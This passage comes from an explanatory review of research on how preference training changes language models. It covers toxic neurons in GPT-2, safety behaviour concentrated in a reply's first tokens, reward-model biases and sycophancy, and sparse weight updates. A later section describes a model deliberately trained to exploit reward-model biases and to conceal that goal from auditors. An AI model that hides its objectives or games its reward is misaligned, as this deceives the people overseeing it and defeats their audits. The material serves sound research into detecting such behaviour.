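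This explanation is right only if the components that produced the behaviour survive training, become less active, and stop producing the behaviour because they are less active. Experiments on small models give fairly good evidence that the components survive, but much weaker evidence that their lower activity explains the change in behaviour. Most of these experiments used DPO to reduce toxic language, and software produced the preference pairs or rewards, so they test the algorithms more than they test human feedback.

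### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the argument its best-known form. They studied GPT-2 medium, an old model with 24 layers and about 355 million parameters. Their method relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = g(x · k_i)

Here x is the residual stream and g is the network's activation function. The key vector k_i determines how strongly neuron i responds to x, and the value vector v_i is what the neuron adds to the stream. Comparing v_i with every token's embedding shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

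To find neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe read the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", another "disgrace" and "coward", and several promote obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer made the model's output less toxic, reducing the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, with little loss of fluency.

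They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and they generated the rejected one by using the toxicity probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and toxicity on the provoking prompts fell to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic vectors fired less strongly after training. Before layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic vectors, training had shifted the residual stream in much the same direction on every prompt, away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic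 vectors instead of removing them.

These small weight changes add up to this shift through neurons that are nearly inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons slightly negative values, not zero. DPO moved most of the relevant value vectors in the direction opposite to the offset, so multiplying them by negative activations produced a shift along the offset. As an invented example, if a neuron has an activation of −0.05 and its value vector moves by 0.001 against the offset, it adds only 0.00005 along the offset. But more than 70,000 neurons come before layer 19, and if 70,000 of them behaved this way, together they would shift the stream by 3.5.

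The similarity of the weights is weaker evidence for the thin-layer view than it looks. Toxicity fell by more than half, so the changes mattered, but we can't tell from their size whether they disabled a mechanism or bypassed it. The lower activations are better evidence, although the experiment is partly circular. The researchers used the same probe to generate the toxic examples for DPO and to select the vectors they later examined, which made those vectors more likely to appear involved.

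Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small and widespread because DPO penalises drift from the reference model. They contrast their result with that of Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mainly added "wrappers" in the late layers. But Lee and colleagues did not test their explanation by training GPT-2 with and without the penalty. The penalty also applies to output probabilities, not weights, so it does not directly require any weight to stay near its old value.

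### PPO and film reviews

DPO learns from fixed pairs, so the offset might have been specific to that kind of training. Anand and Getzen (2024) looked for a similar offset after PPO in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, a course project at Brown University. They used a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on film reviews, and the reward came from a sentiment classifier rather than human feedback. On held-out prompts, PPO raised the average sentiment of the model's continuations from 0.27 to 0.80.

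Almost all the modified weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, an angle of about one degree at most. Anand and Getzen had used a probe to find value vectors that promote negative words, and these also remained after PPO. One promoted "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless" both before and after training. When the researchers allowed only two or four layers to change, the weights changed slightly more, but most similarities stayed well above 0.9995.

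The activations fit the offset account less well. If PPO had simply moved the residual stream out of the region where negative neurons respond, the ten most negative vectors should all have become less active, but some became more active. Anand and Getzen suggest this happened because their selection of vectors was partly random. Another possibility is that PPO relied on other neurons to outweigh the negative ones. Negative words did receive less support overall when measured with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at intermediate layers to show which words it favours there.

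They also tried to make PPO remove the negative vectors by adding a reward for changing them. They could not find a setting that removed the vectors' negative content without making the model's language break down. Their search was brief, so removal may still be possible. The same neurons may also serve other purposes, in which case deleting them would harm those functions too.

In an earlier exploratory study, the research group EleutherAI trained GPT-2 small in the opposite direction, towards negative film reviews. After "This movie was really", the original model gave "good" and "bad" about the same probability. After PPO, "bad" was about seven times as likely as "good". Copying the outputs of two attention heads in layer 10 from the trained model into the original was enough to make "bad" more likely than "good" there too. The change looks far more localised than the offset in Lee and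 colleagues' model, but it could only have appeared in the last two layers, because the training software had frozen the others. The copying experiment also used only one prompt.

Lee and colleagues, as well as Anand and Getzen, found that intervening inside the trained network can at least partly restore suppressed behaviour. This is good evidence that components capable of producing the behaviour survived, but it does not show that the behaviour stopped mainly because those components were less active.

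### Why quieter toxic neurons are not enough

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger models, using the same kind of artificial preference pairs. In each model, they identified the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with a toxicity probe. They then set only those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

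The toxic neurons accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Most of the reduction in toxicity therefore came from outside these neurons, even in GPT-2 medium, the model on which Lee and colleagues had based their account.

Yang and colleagues found small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons ended up contributing less to the toxic direction, while the rest contributed more. A neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity contributes less when its activation falls, and one whose vector points away contributes less when its activation rises. The researchers sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by the direction of the value vector and whether the original activation was positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only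 neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations.

The table gives average toxicity scores for the four models. For the last two columns, the researchers changed the original model's activations but not its weights.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
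| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

Changing all four groups reproduced at least 85 per cent of DPO's effect in every model, and exceeded the full effect in two. The four groups contain every neuron that moved away from the toxic direction, more than half of the total, and none that moved towards it. Because the researchers chose the neurons by the direction of their movement, a large reduction in toxicity is to be expected. The result does show that the effect depends on many neurons, but the division into four groups may do little to explain it.

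The division also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues represented it by three directions in GPT-2 medium, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so the groups no longer had a clear meaning. The low share for the 256 toxic neurons is harder to dismiss, although a different probe would probably select a somewhat different set.

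Yang and colleagues reject the explanation based on toxic neurons but keep the conclusion that training leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked". They reason that if DPO's effect comes from tiny shifts everywhere, a small disturbance anywhere might undo it. The measurements alone don't establish this, because an effect spread across 200,000 neurons could be fragile, since each shift is small, or robust, since no single neuron matters much.

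### How much of the suppression lasts

Trying to bring the behaviour back is a better test of whether it was removed or only suppressed. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) did this with several methods. In GPT-2 medium, DPO reduced toxicity on a standard set of prompts from 0.513 to 0.224, and the most successful attempt at reversal raised it to 0.660, higher than before DPO. The thin-layer view predicts this kind of result.

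In Gemma 2B, DPO reduced toxicity from 0.486 to 0.244, and the most successful attempt to reverse this raised it to only 0.304, leaving about three-quarters of the reduction in place. Stronger attempts might have succeeded, so this doesn't prove that DPO removed anything. But its effect was evidently harder to reverse in Gemma 2B than in GPT-2, even though the algorithm was the same, so results from GPT-2 should not be taken as typical of larger models.

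The training objective also affects whether a behaviour is removed or only suppressed. DPO needs only to make toxic text less probable, and an objective based only on the output creates no pressure to erase a representation that has stopped affecting that output. Sepahvand and colleagues' method also trains the network until a small classifier has trouble telling toxic words from harmless ones by their activations in the last block. On a sample toxic text, this method made large changes in the later layers at the toxic words, while DPO made smaller changes across many layers and words. In GPT-2 medium, their method reduced toxicity to 0.206, and no attempt at reversal raised it above 0.308.

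It is uncertain whether any of these findings about DPO apply to PPO. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) report that PPO largely preserved the geometry of a model's preference representations, while DPO rotated and weakened its features.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Training can also affect only a small part of each reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, whose chat versions had gone through their developers' safety training. These are closer to deployed systems than a GPT-2 model trained on artificial pairs. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

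After the opening words, the rest of a refusal may need little further training. The base version of Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. Starting its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and people who begin to refuse usually continue, so a base model already tends to complete a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its goal by making the opening words of a refusal more probable.

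To test whether the chat models had been changed in this way, Qi and colleagues ran harmful answers through each chat model and its base version and compared the next-token probabilities at every position. The KL divergence between the two was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Some of this decline may be unrelated to safety, because text becomes more predictable as it goes on, and two models' probabilities have less room to differ when the next token is predictable. Comparing the chat model with one fine-tuned on harmless data would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety training.

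Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use the same predictability to explain why training concentrates on the opening. They measured the probability that two base models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave each token of a written refusal. It rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at around 0.5. Imitation training has less to correct when the right token already has a high probability. For a single token, it pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. This factor is 0.95 when p is 0.05, and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

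Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal at late positions nearly vanishes for both SFT and DPO, but the proof assumes that the tokens there have probabilities close to 1. At the measured probability of 0.5, the signal is still 0.5, about half of what an unexpected opening word receives. They acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. Predictability can therefore explain why later tokens change less, but not why they would hardly change at all.

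For RLHF the explanation has to be different, because the policy learns from its own replies. Qi and colleagues point out that once a policy almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise what would come next. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns a related idea into a theorem. Let h_t be the expected harm of a reply, given its first t tokens. Young shows that position t contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

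E[Cov(h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t))]

The covariance measures whether the choice of token y_t affects how harmful the full reply is. Suppose a policy opens with "Sorry" half the time and always goes on to refuse, and opens with "Sure" the other half and always goes on to comply. If refusing scores 0 and complying scores 1, expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. Later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the gradient at their positions is zero however long training lasts. If some replies that opened with "Sorry" later turned harmful, the gradient would also be nonzero at the tokens where they turned.

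Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment. The theorem supports this only when the opening settles the outcome, which is an empirical question. The theorem also covers only the direct training signal at each position. Because all positions share the same weights, an update to the first token can affect later ones. Young proposes training the policy on partial replies that have already gone wrong and penalising it for failing to recover. In the idealised solution, a penalty of strength b adds b to the log-odds of recovery at a given position. With b = 5, a 1 per cent chance of recovery becomes 60 per cent.

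The preference data may contribute too. *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate study by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the signal distinguishing preferred replies from rejected ones often lies in their early tokens. If so, an algorithm that treated every position equally could still learn mostly from the beginning of each reply.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and attributes the concentration to autoregressive training itself, whether the method is SFT, RLHF or DPO. Later experiments make that hard to accept as a general rule. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Across three models, standard DPO had some effect even between tokens 20 and 100, where its average suppression of unsafe text was 3.3, and the staged version raised this to 9.0.

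The change can also peak later in the response. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, then a reply. Its divergence from an unaligned version is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades afterwards. This fits Young's analysis better than a rule about opening tokens, because the divergence is greatest near the decision about whether to help. In an ordinary chat model, that decision often comes in the first few words.

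A model may also detect harm at points in a reply where training has done little to change its behaviour. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it at various points in a reply, and probed the activations there. The probes separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply grew longer, while activations at the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. A longer harmful reply contains more evidence of harm, so the base model might show the same trend.

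## Whether the trained model represents the reward

A model's activations can carry information about harm that has little effect on its replies, and the same may be true of information about reward. The claim that a model "has learned the reward" is therefore ambiguous. It may refer to the reward model, which is a separate network, or to the reward implied by the policy's probabilities, which anyone can calculate by comparing them with the reference model's. Some researchers mean a pattern in the policy's activations that rises and falls with reward. Others mean that the policy has reward as a goal, so it estimates what will earn reward and uses the estimate to choose its reply.

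None of these guarantees the next. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to longer replies. If training stops early, or the policy never samples a long reply, the policy's probabilities will barely reflect this preference. If long replies do become more probable, the policy still needn't contain anything that tracks length or reward. Training could have changed only the unembedding matrix, slightly lowering the logit of the end-of-reply token at every position. The residual stream for any given text would then be the same as before training. An activation that does track length may also play no part in choosing replies. A base model may well have one already, because length helps to predict when a text will end.

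A policy with reward as its goal would write long replies because it estimated that length earns reward. Given good evidence that the reward had changed to favor short ones, it would switch, whereas a policy with only a habit of writing long replies would keep writing them. The two behave identically during training, so distinguishing them requires a situation that training did not include.

### What a reward model computes

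A reward model is in one respect easier to analyse than a policy, because it produces one number instead of a probability for every token. Its last step multiplies the final activation vector h by a fixed vector w and adds a constant:

r = w · h + b

Since h is the sum of everything the layers have added to the residual stream, the reward splits into a contribution from each attention block and each MLP. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library built around this decomposition and applies it to two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. In one of them, Skywork-Reward, the last three MLPs dominated. On a pair of replies that differed in helpfulness, they contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward.

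When Nadaf swapped activations between the better and the worse reply, the late MLPs had almost no effect on the reward, while the first layer's MLP changed it by 30.31 units, so the judgement may not happen in the late layers. Across three pairs for each model, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and its effect when swapped averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for the other model, ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, in that other components can make up for a missing late MLP but not for a missing early one. The first layer's large effect may also come partly from the replies' different wording, since swapping that layer's output replaces much of the information about which words each reply contains.

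Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts and added each to Skywork-Reward's residual stream. All six raised the reward. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposite concepts, but confidence raised the reward by 0.77 per unit added and hedging by 0.71, so their directions probably share something that has little to do with either concept. In all six cases, the effect was about 2.9 times the cosine similarity between the direction and w, so adding the directions revealed little beyond what could be learned from the cosine similarities.

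Another way to study a reward model is to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt, without examining the model's internals. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply, about 256,000 tokens for models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3. In the smallest model, "LOVE" and "felicity" scored about 4.5. The lowest scores, below −9, went to words such as "killers" and "massacres", but also to "blacks". Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful replies taught some reward models to penalise mentions of groups that hateful text often targets.

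The rankings differed a good deal between models, even between models from one developer. They also depended on the wording of the prompt. The scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this. One-word replies are unlike most of the data used to train reward models, so some of the odd scores may never matter in practice, although Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer sequences. Because reward models differ this much, two policies trained against reward models with similar aims may have been rewarded for different things. An investigator who looks for "the reward" inside a policy therefore needs to know which reward model its developers used.

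Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, combined both approaches by measuring biases in five reward models and then trying to remove those biases from the activations. To test for length bias, they used correct answers to school mathematics problems, each in a concise and a wordy version. They derived a direction for wordiness in the last layer from the average activations on each version, and deleted it before the model computed its score. The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer above a wordy right one, perhaps because their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length. Deleting the direction reduced the bias in both cases.

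Hedging worked in much the same way. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. After the hedging direction was deleted, each model scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers above direct ones where it had not. The direction seems to have carried a general penalty for hedging, separate from whatever the model computes about which answer is right. *SteerRM* (2026) applies the same idea to formatting by suppressing the relevant sparse autoencoder features in an existing reward model.

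Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models now favoured the wrong answer in between 24 and 63 per cent of cases. Deleting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. Computing whether a reply agrees with the user is useful to a reward model because users are often right, and one direction can't separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one.

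These experiments show what a reward model computes, but the policy never contains the reward model, which a developer can discard after training. Fein and colleagues did not examine what a policy learns from a corrected reward model. In their closest test, a model with fixed weights wrote 64 answers to each mathematics problem and the reward model picked one. Deleting the length direction raised the accuracy of the picked answers slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. To test what a policy learns, researchers could train one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare their behaviour and activations. Nadaf lists a version of this experiment as future work.

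### The reward implied by the policy's probabilities

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, takes β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant for the prompt, as the reward that a policy implies for a reply. Applied to the earlier example of three replies, with β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | Reference probability | Probability after training | Log of new over old | Log ratio plus 0.56 |
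|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Decent | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Very good | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.44 | 2 |

The log ratios are one unit apart, just as the original rewards were. The constant, 0.56, is the logarithm of Z, which was 1.75. Someone who had the two models would also need the reward for at least one reply to work it out. Because the constant differs from prompt to prompt, the log ratios can rank replies to one prompt but can't show whether a good answer to one question earned more than a good answer to another. The calculation also assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped before then, the log ratios may not match the reward model's scores.

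The comparison with the reference model is essential because raw probabilities reflect everything a model learned about English. When Christian and colleagues looked directly at the probabilities that fine-tuned language models gave to one-word answers, those for common tokens such as "The" and "A" were too high. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes at least what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

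A lookup table that stored the same probabilities as a neural network would give the same implied rewards, so the calculation does not locate a reward inside the policy. The calculation also works if there was never a reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that every language model defines an implicit reward in this way. For example, if a model is fine-tuned on cookery books and compared with its base version, its implied reward favours recipes, even though nobody rated anything.

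Razin and colleagues also show that a policy's implied reward can rank replies accurately even when the policy fails to generate correct ones. They trained Pythia-1B, a small base model, on descriptions of graphs. For each graph, the preferred reply was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected reply was an ordering of the points that did not form one. On new graphs, the model's implied reward ranked the real cycle first in 99.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 98.0 per cent for a conventional reward model trained from the same base. But when the researchers asked the trained policy for cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for graphs from the training set.

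They prove that this is possible in general. To rank every correct reply above every incorrect one by a margin δ, a policy needs to raise the total probability of correct replies by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the margin is five times β, that factor is 148. Correct replies with a combined probability of one in a billion could then rise to about one in seven million, and the policy would rank replies perfectly even though correct ones were still far too rare for anyone ever to see. An investigator could calculate an excellent reward function for Hamiltonian cycles from such a policy, but it would be strange to say that the policy was trying to produce such cycles.

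The implied reward is also sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues trained conventional and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference data and loss. When they paraphrased or translated the test replies, the conventional models were usually more accurate. A conventional reward model computes its score from a hidden vector, and replies with the same meaning can have similar vectors. An implied reward is a sum over particular tokens, so raising it for one phrasing may not raise it for another with the same meaning, and may even lower it.

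Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found that DPO's implied reward fits its training data about as well as a conventional reward model but generalises worse when the data change. The later study narrows this finding, because implicit reward models matched or outperformed conventional ones on mathematics and code, which were new subjects and not just new wording. If a policy's implied reward changes when someone rephrases a reply, it is at best a rough guide to any internal estimate of what people want.

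### Activations that track reward

Evidence about the policy's internals has to come from its activations. In an early attempt to find such evidence, Marks and colleagues introduced the term "learned feedback pattern" for differences in a model's activations that result from feedback training and improve its performance on the task. Their film-review experiment used three models with 70 to 160 million parameters. If the models had learned the word scores that determined their reward, a probe on sparse autoencoder features should have recovered those scores.

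The probes mostly failed to rank words in the order of their true scores. Marks and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two lists order each pair of items and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.093 for Pythia-160M, 0.042 for Pythia-70M and 0.023 for GPT-Neo-125M, and only the Pythia-160M result was statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.093 means that the probe ordered about 55 per cent of word pairs correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones. They gave the right sign to 76 to 82 per cent of positive words and 84 to 92 per cent of negative words, though the GPT-Neo probe scored "precious" at −0.81 when its true score was 2.7.

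Marks and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned such fine distinctions, and the probes were indeed more accurate for words that the models wrote often. But the weak correlation could also come from the labels used to train the probes. Each label was an activation distance, which reflects every difference between two words, including how common they are and how people use them, so the reward may account for little of it.

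In two further tasks, Marks and colleagues added Gemma 2B to the three small models and used DPO to make the models more helpful and harmless, or more toxic. The probes only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. But another language model had rewritten the test texts to be clearly better or worse, and the labels again came from activation distances whose sign depended on whether the text was the better or worse version. The probes may simply have separated harmful text from harmless text, which was probably possible with the base models' activations too. The researchers compared their probes with one that had random weights, but a properly trained probe on each model as it was before DPO would have been a more informative comparison. They say that their method doesn't explain how the features they found affect the reward or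 each other.

Researchers can predict preferences from activations without finding anything that represents reward. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from a few sparse features of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Its most useful features for judging truthfulness include one for untrue remarks, one for disagreement and one for joking. Any model that handles English well needs concepts like these, and researchers can combine them into a good predictor of reward even if the model itself never does.

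The more recent *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for an estimate of success that the network might use while it writes. It covers several open models, including Qwen models trained with RLVR on mathematics, so the reward here is for a correct answer. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from one layer's activations, the probability that the model would answer correctly. When they discarded most of the probe's inputs, fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinates were enough to predict success about as well as all of them, even before the model had written any of its answer. They call these coordinates value neurons. They also found another small set, which they call dopamine neurons, that tracks changes in the chance of success, such as a rise from 0.4 to 0.9 after a paragraph of working.

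To test whether the value neurons matter, the researchers set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one layer at a time, for layers 2 to 5. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 percentage points on three reasoning benchmarks but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall.

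These effects are large, but they don't establish that the model relies on the neurons' estimate of success. The selected coordinates may simply hold large values, in which case zeroing them would disturb the later layers regardless of what they represent. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and call their evidence preliminary. The contrast with factual recall is limited evidence against it, because a small disturbance has many more chances to cause an error in a long solution than in a one-line answer. Replacing the coordinates with their values from other problems, as Yavuz did for capital cities, would be a more informative test.

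Reinforcement learning may not have created these neurons. Two Qwen models that different teams trained from the same base had value neurons in many of the same positions. The simplest explanation is that both models inherited them from the base. An estimate of whether an argument is going well can help a base model predict text, since texts that contain a mistake often continue differently from texts that don't.

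Even a well-supported estimate of success is not necessarily a goal. The network might use it to choose how confident to sound, or not use it at all. Researchers could test this by artificially raising the estimate while the model is making a mistake. If the model then stopped checking its work, that would be evidence that the estimate helps control what it does next.

### A planted goal

It is hard to establish that a policy has a goal without knowing what the goal would be. Anthropic therefore trained a model with the goal of exploiting biases in reward models, and trained it to hide that goal. In 2025, four teams investigated this model in what Anthropic called an auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a later open version built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is far larger than most models studied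 in this field.

They trained the model to pursue the objective in stages. First they trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Next they sampled six replies to each of many ordinary prompts, with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score for four of the six. A language model counted the biases that each reply exploited, and the researchers used DPO to favour the two highest-scoring replies over the two lowest. In a last round of DPO, they trained the model to conceal the objective when questioned. The reward thus came from the language model's count, and the procedure used neither a conventional reward model nor human preferences.

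The main evidence for a goal is that the model exploited five biases more often after DPO than before, even though the researchers had kept them out of the DPO data. Imitation training on the high-scoring replies made it exploit them less. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had internalised an objective. However, the synthetic documents had also described these five biases, so DPO may have strengthened a tendency to behave as the documents describe, without any wider aim of pleasing reward models.

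Another of their tests can separate these explanations. They gave the model a set of news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. A model that aims to please reward models should adopt the preference more readily when the article attributes it to a reward model than to, say, a mathematician. In the Llama version, the difference was small and the error ranges largely overlapped. In the version Anthropic built from Claude Haiku, one of its smaller models, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general goal is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Llama.

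After the concealment training, the Llama model almost never discussed reward-model biases, even when an automated interrogator already had a list of them. Before that training, the interrogator could readily get the model to discuss them. The researchers also tested it indirectly by having it write the user's next message or complete a passage about an assistant that was behaving oddly. In Anthropic's original model, these methods had exposed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples respectively. In the Llama version, both rates were close to zero.

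The model's activations were more revealing. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary Llama to examine the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One fired wherever the model exploited a bias, including on needless decimal places, film recommendations, population figures in brackets and encouragement to vote. These have nothing obvious in common except that the synthetic documents described them all as things reward models score highly. The same feature also fired on the documents themselves.

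This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a representation of the reward in a policy, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the objective. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so its name would have revealed little about the objective. The evidence also covers only when the feature fires, not the effect of removing it. Removing it should reduce the chocolate and the decimal places together if it represents the goal, but might change very little if it only marks text that resembles the synthetic documents.

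The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because the model read documents describing what reward models score highly and learned from replies written under an instruction to maximise that score. Ordinary RLHF only updates the policy to make some of its replies more probable. If the reward model favours long replies, a habit of writing at length gets as much reward as a plan to exploit the reward model, and is probably easier to learn. However, pretraining text contains discussions of RLHF, so a policy might still connect its own training with what it has read. Reward hacking in production training is better evidence on that point. Repeating the experiment with the same rewards, but without the synthetic documents and the instructions, would show whether rewards alone can join dozens of separate habits into one objective.

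## What changes in the weights and circuits

The most direct way to look for training's effects on a model is to subtract its old weights from its new ones. This requires no probe or choice of prompts, but it yields billions of numbers with no indication of what each one does, so researchers summarise them.

The simplest summary is update sparsity, the share of weights that training left unchanged:

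sparsity = 1 − (changed weights / all weights)

This measures how widely training altered the network, but not how much the alterations matter.

Update rank is the number of independent directions in which the change to a single weight matrix, ΔW = W_after − W_before, can shift the matrix's output. Sparsity does not determine rank. Adding 0.001 to every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes a million weights but has rank 1, because the output always shifts along the same direction. Adding 0.001 only along the diagonal changes one weight in a thousand but has rank 1,000, the maximum. A low rank would leave an investigator with few directions to examine. A high rank is less informative, because rank counts every direction equally, however small the change along it.

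Circuit overlap is the share of a behaviour's original circuit that reappears in the circuit extracted after training. Unlike sparsity and rank, it is tied to a particular behaviour, but it depends on the extraction method and means little unless compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the new circuit contains half of all the attention heads, a random selection of the same size would include about half of the original circuit's heads.

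### Sparse updates in every layer

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they extend to DPO and similar methods. The comparison covered seven algorithms, including PPO, DPO and GRPO, and included both preference tuning and training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after SFT.

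The changes were spread across the layers. Updates to nearly every matrix were about equally sparse, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. In the four models with reported update ranks, the average rank was between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum.

Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice from one checkpoint with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7 per cent of the weights. Of the weights changed in the first run, 60.5 per cent also changed in the second, against 36.7 per cent expected by chance. They then compared a DPO run with a run that used different data and a different algorithm, PRIME, which is on-policy and also rewards intermediate steps. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1 per cent changed under PRIME too, against 23.0 per cent expected by chance.

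They conclude from this that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork, which the pretrained model already contains in some form. If so, an investigator could perhaps find the subnetwork and study it separately.

### Why few changed weights do not imply a small mechanism

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged, but it still changed about 1.5 billion of them, scattered through every layer.

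The unchanged weights also help to produce the new behaviour. If training alters a weight in layer 3, the residual stream changes, and later heads and MLPs respond to that change using their original weights. The offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 worked this way, making existing toxic neurons fire less. A circuit for a new behaviour could therefore consist mostly of weights that training never changed. SFT could also change almost every weight and still have a simple effect, such as a shift along one direction.

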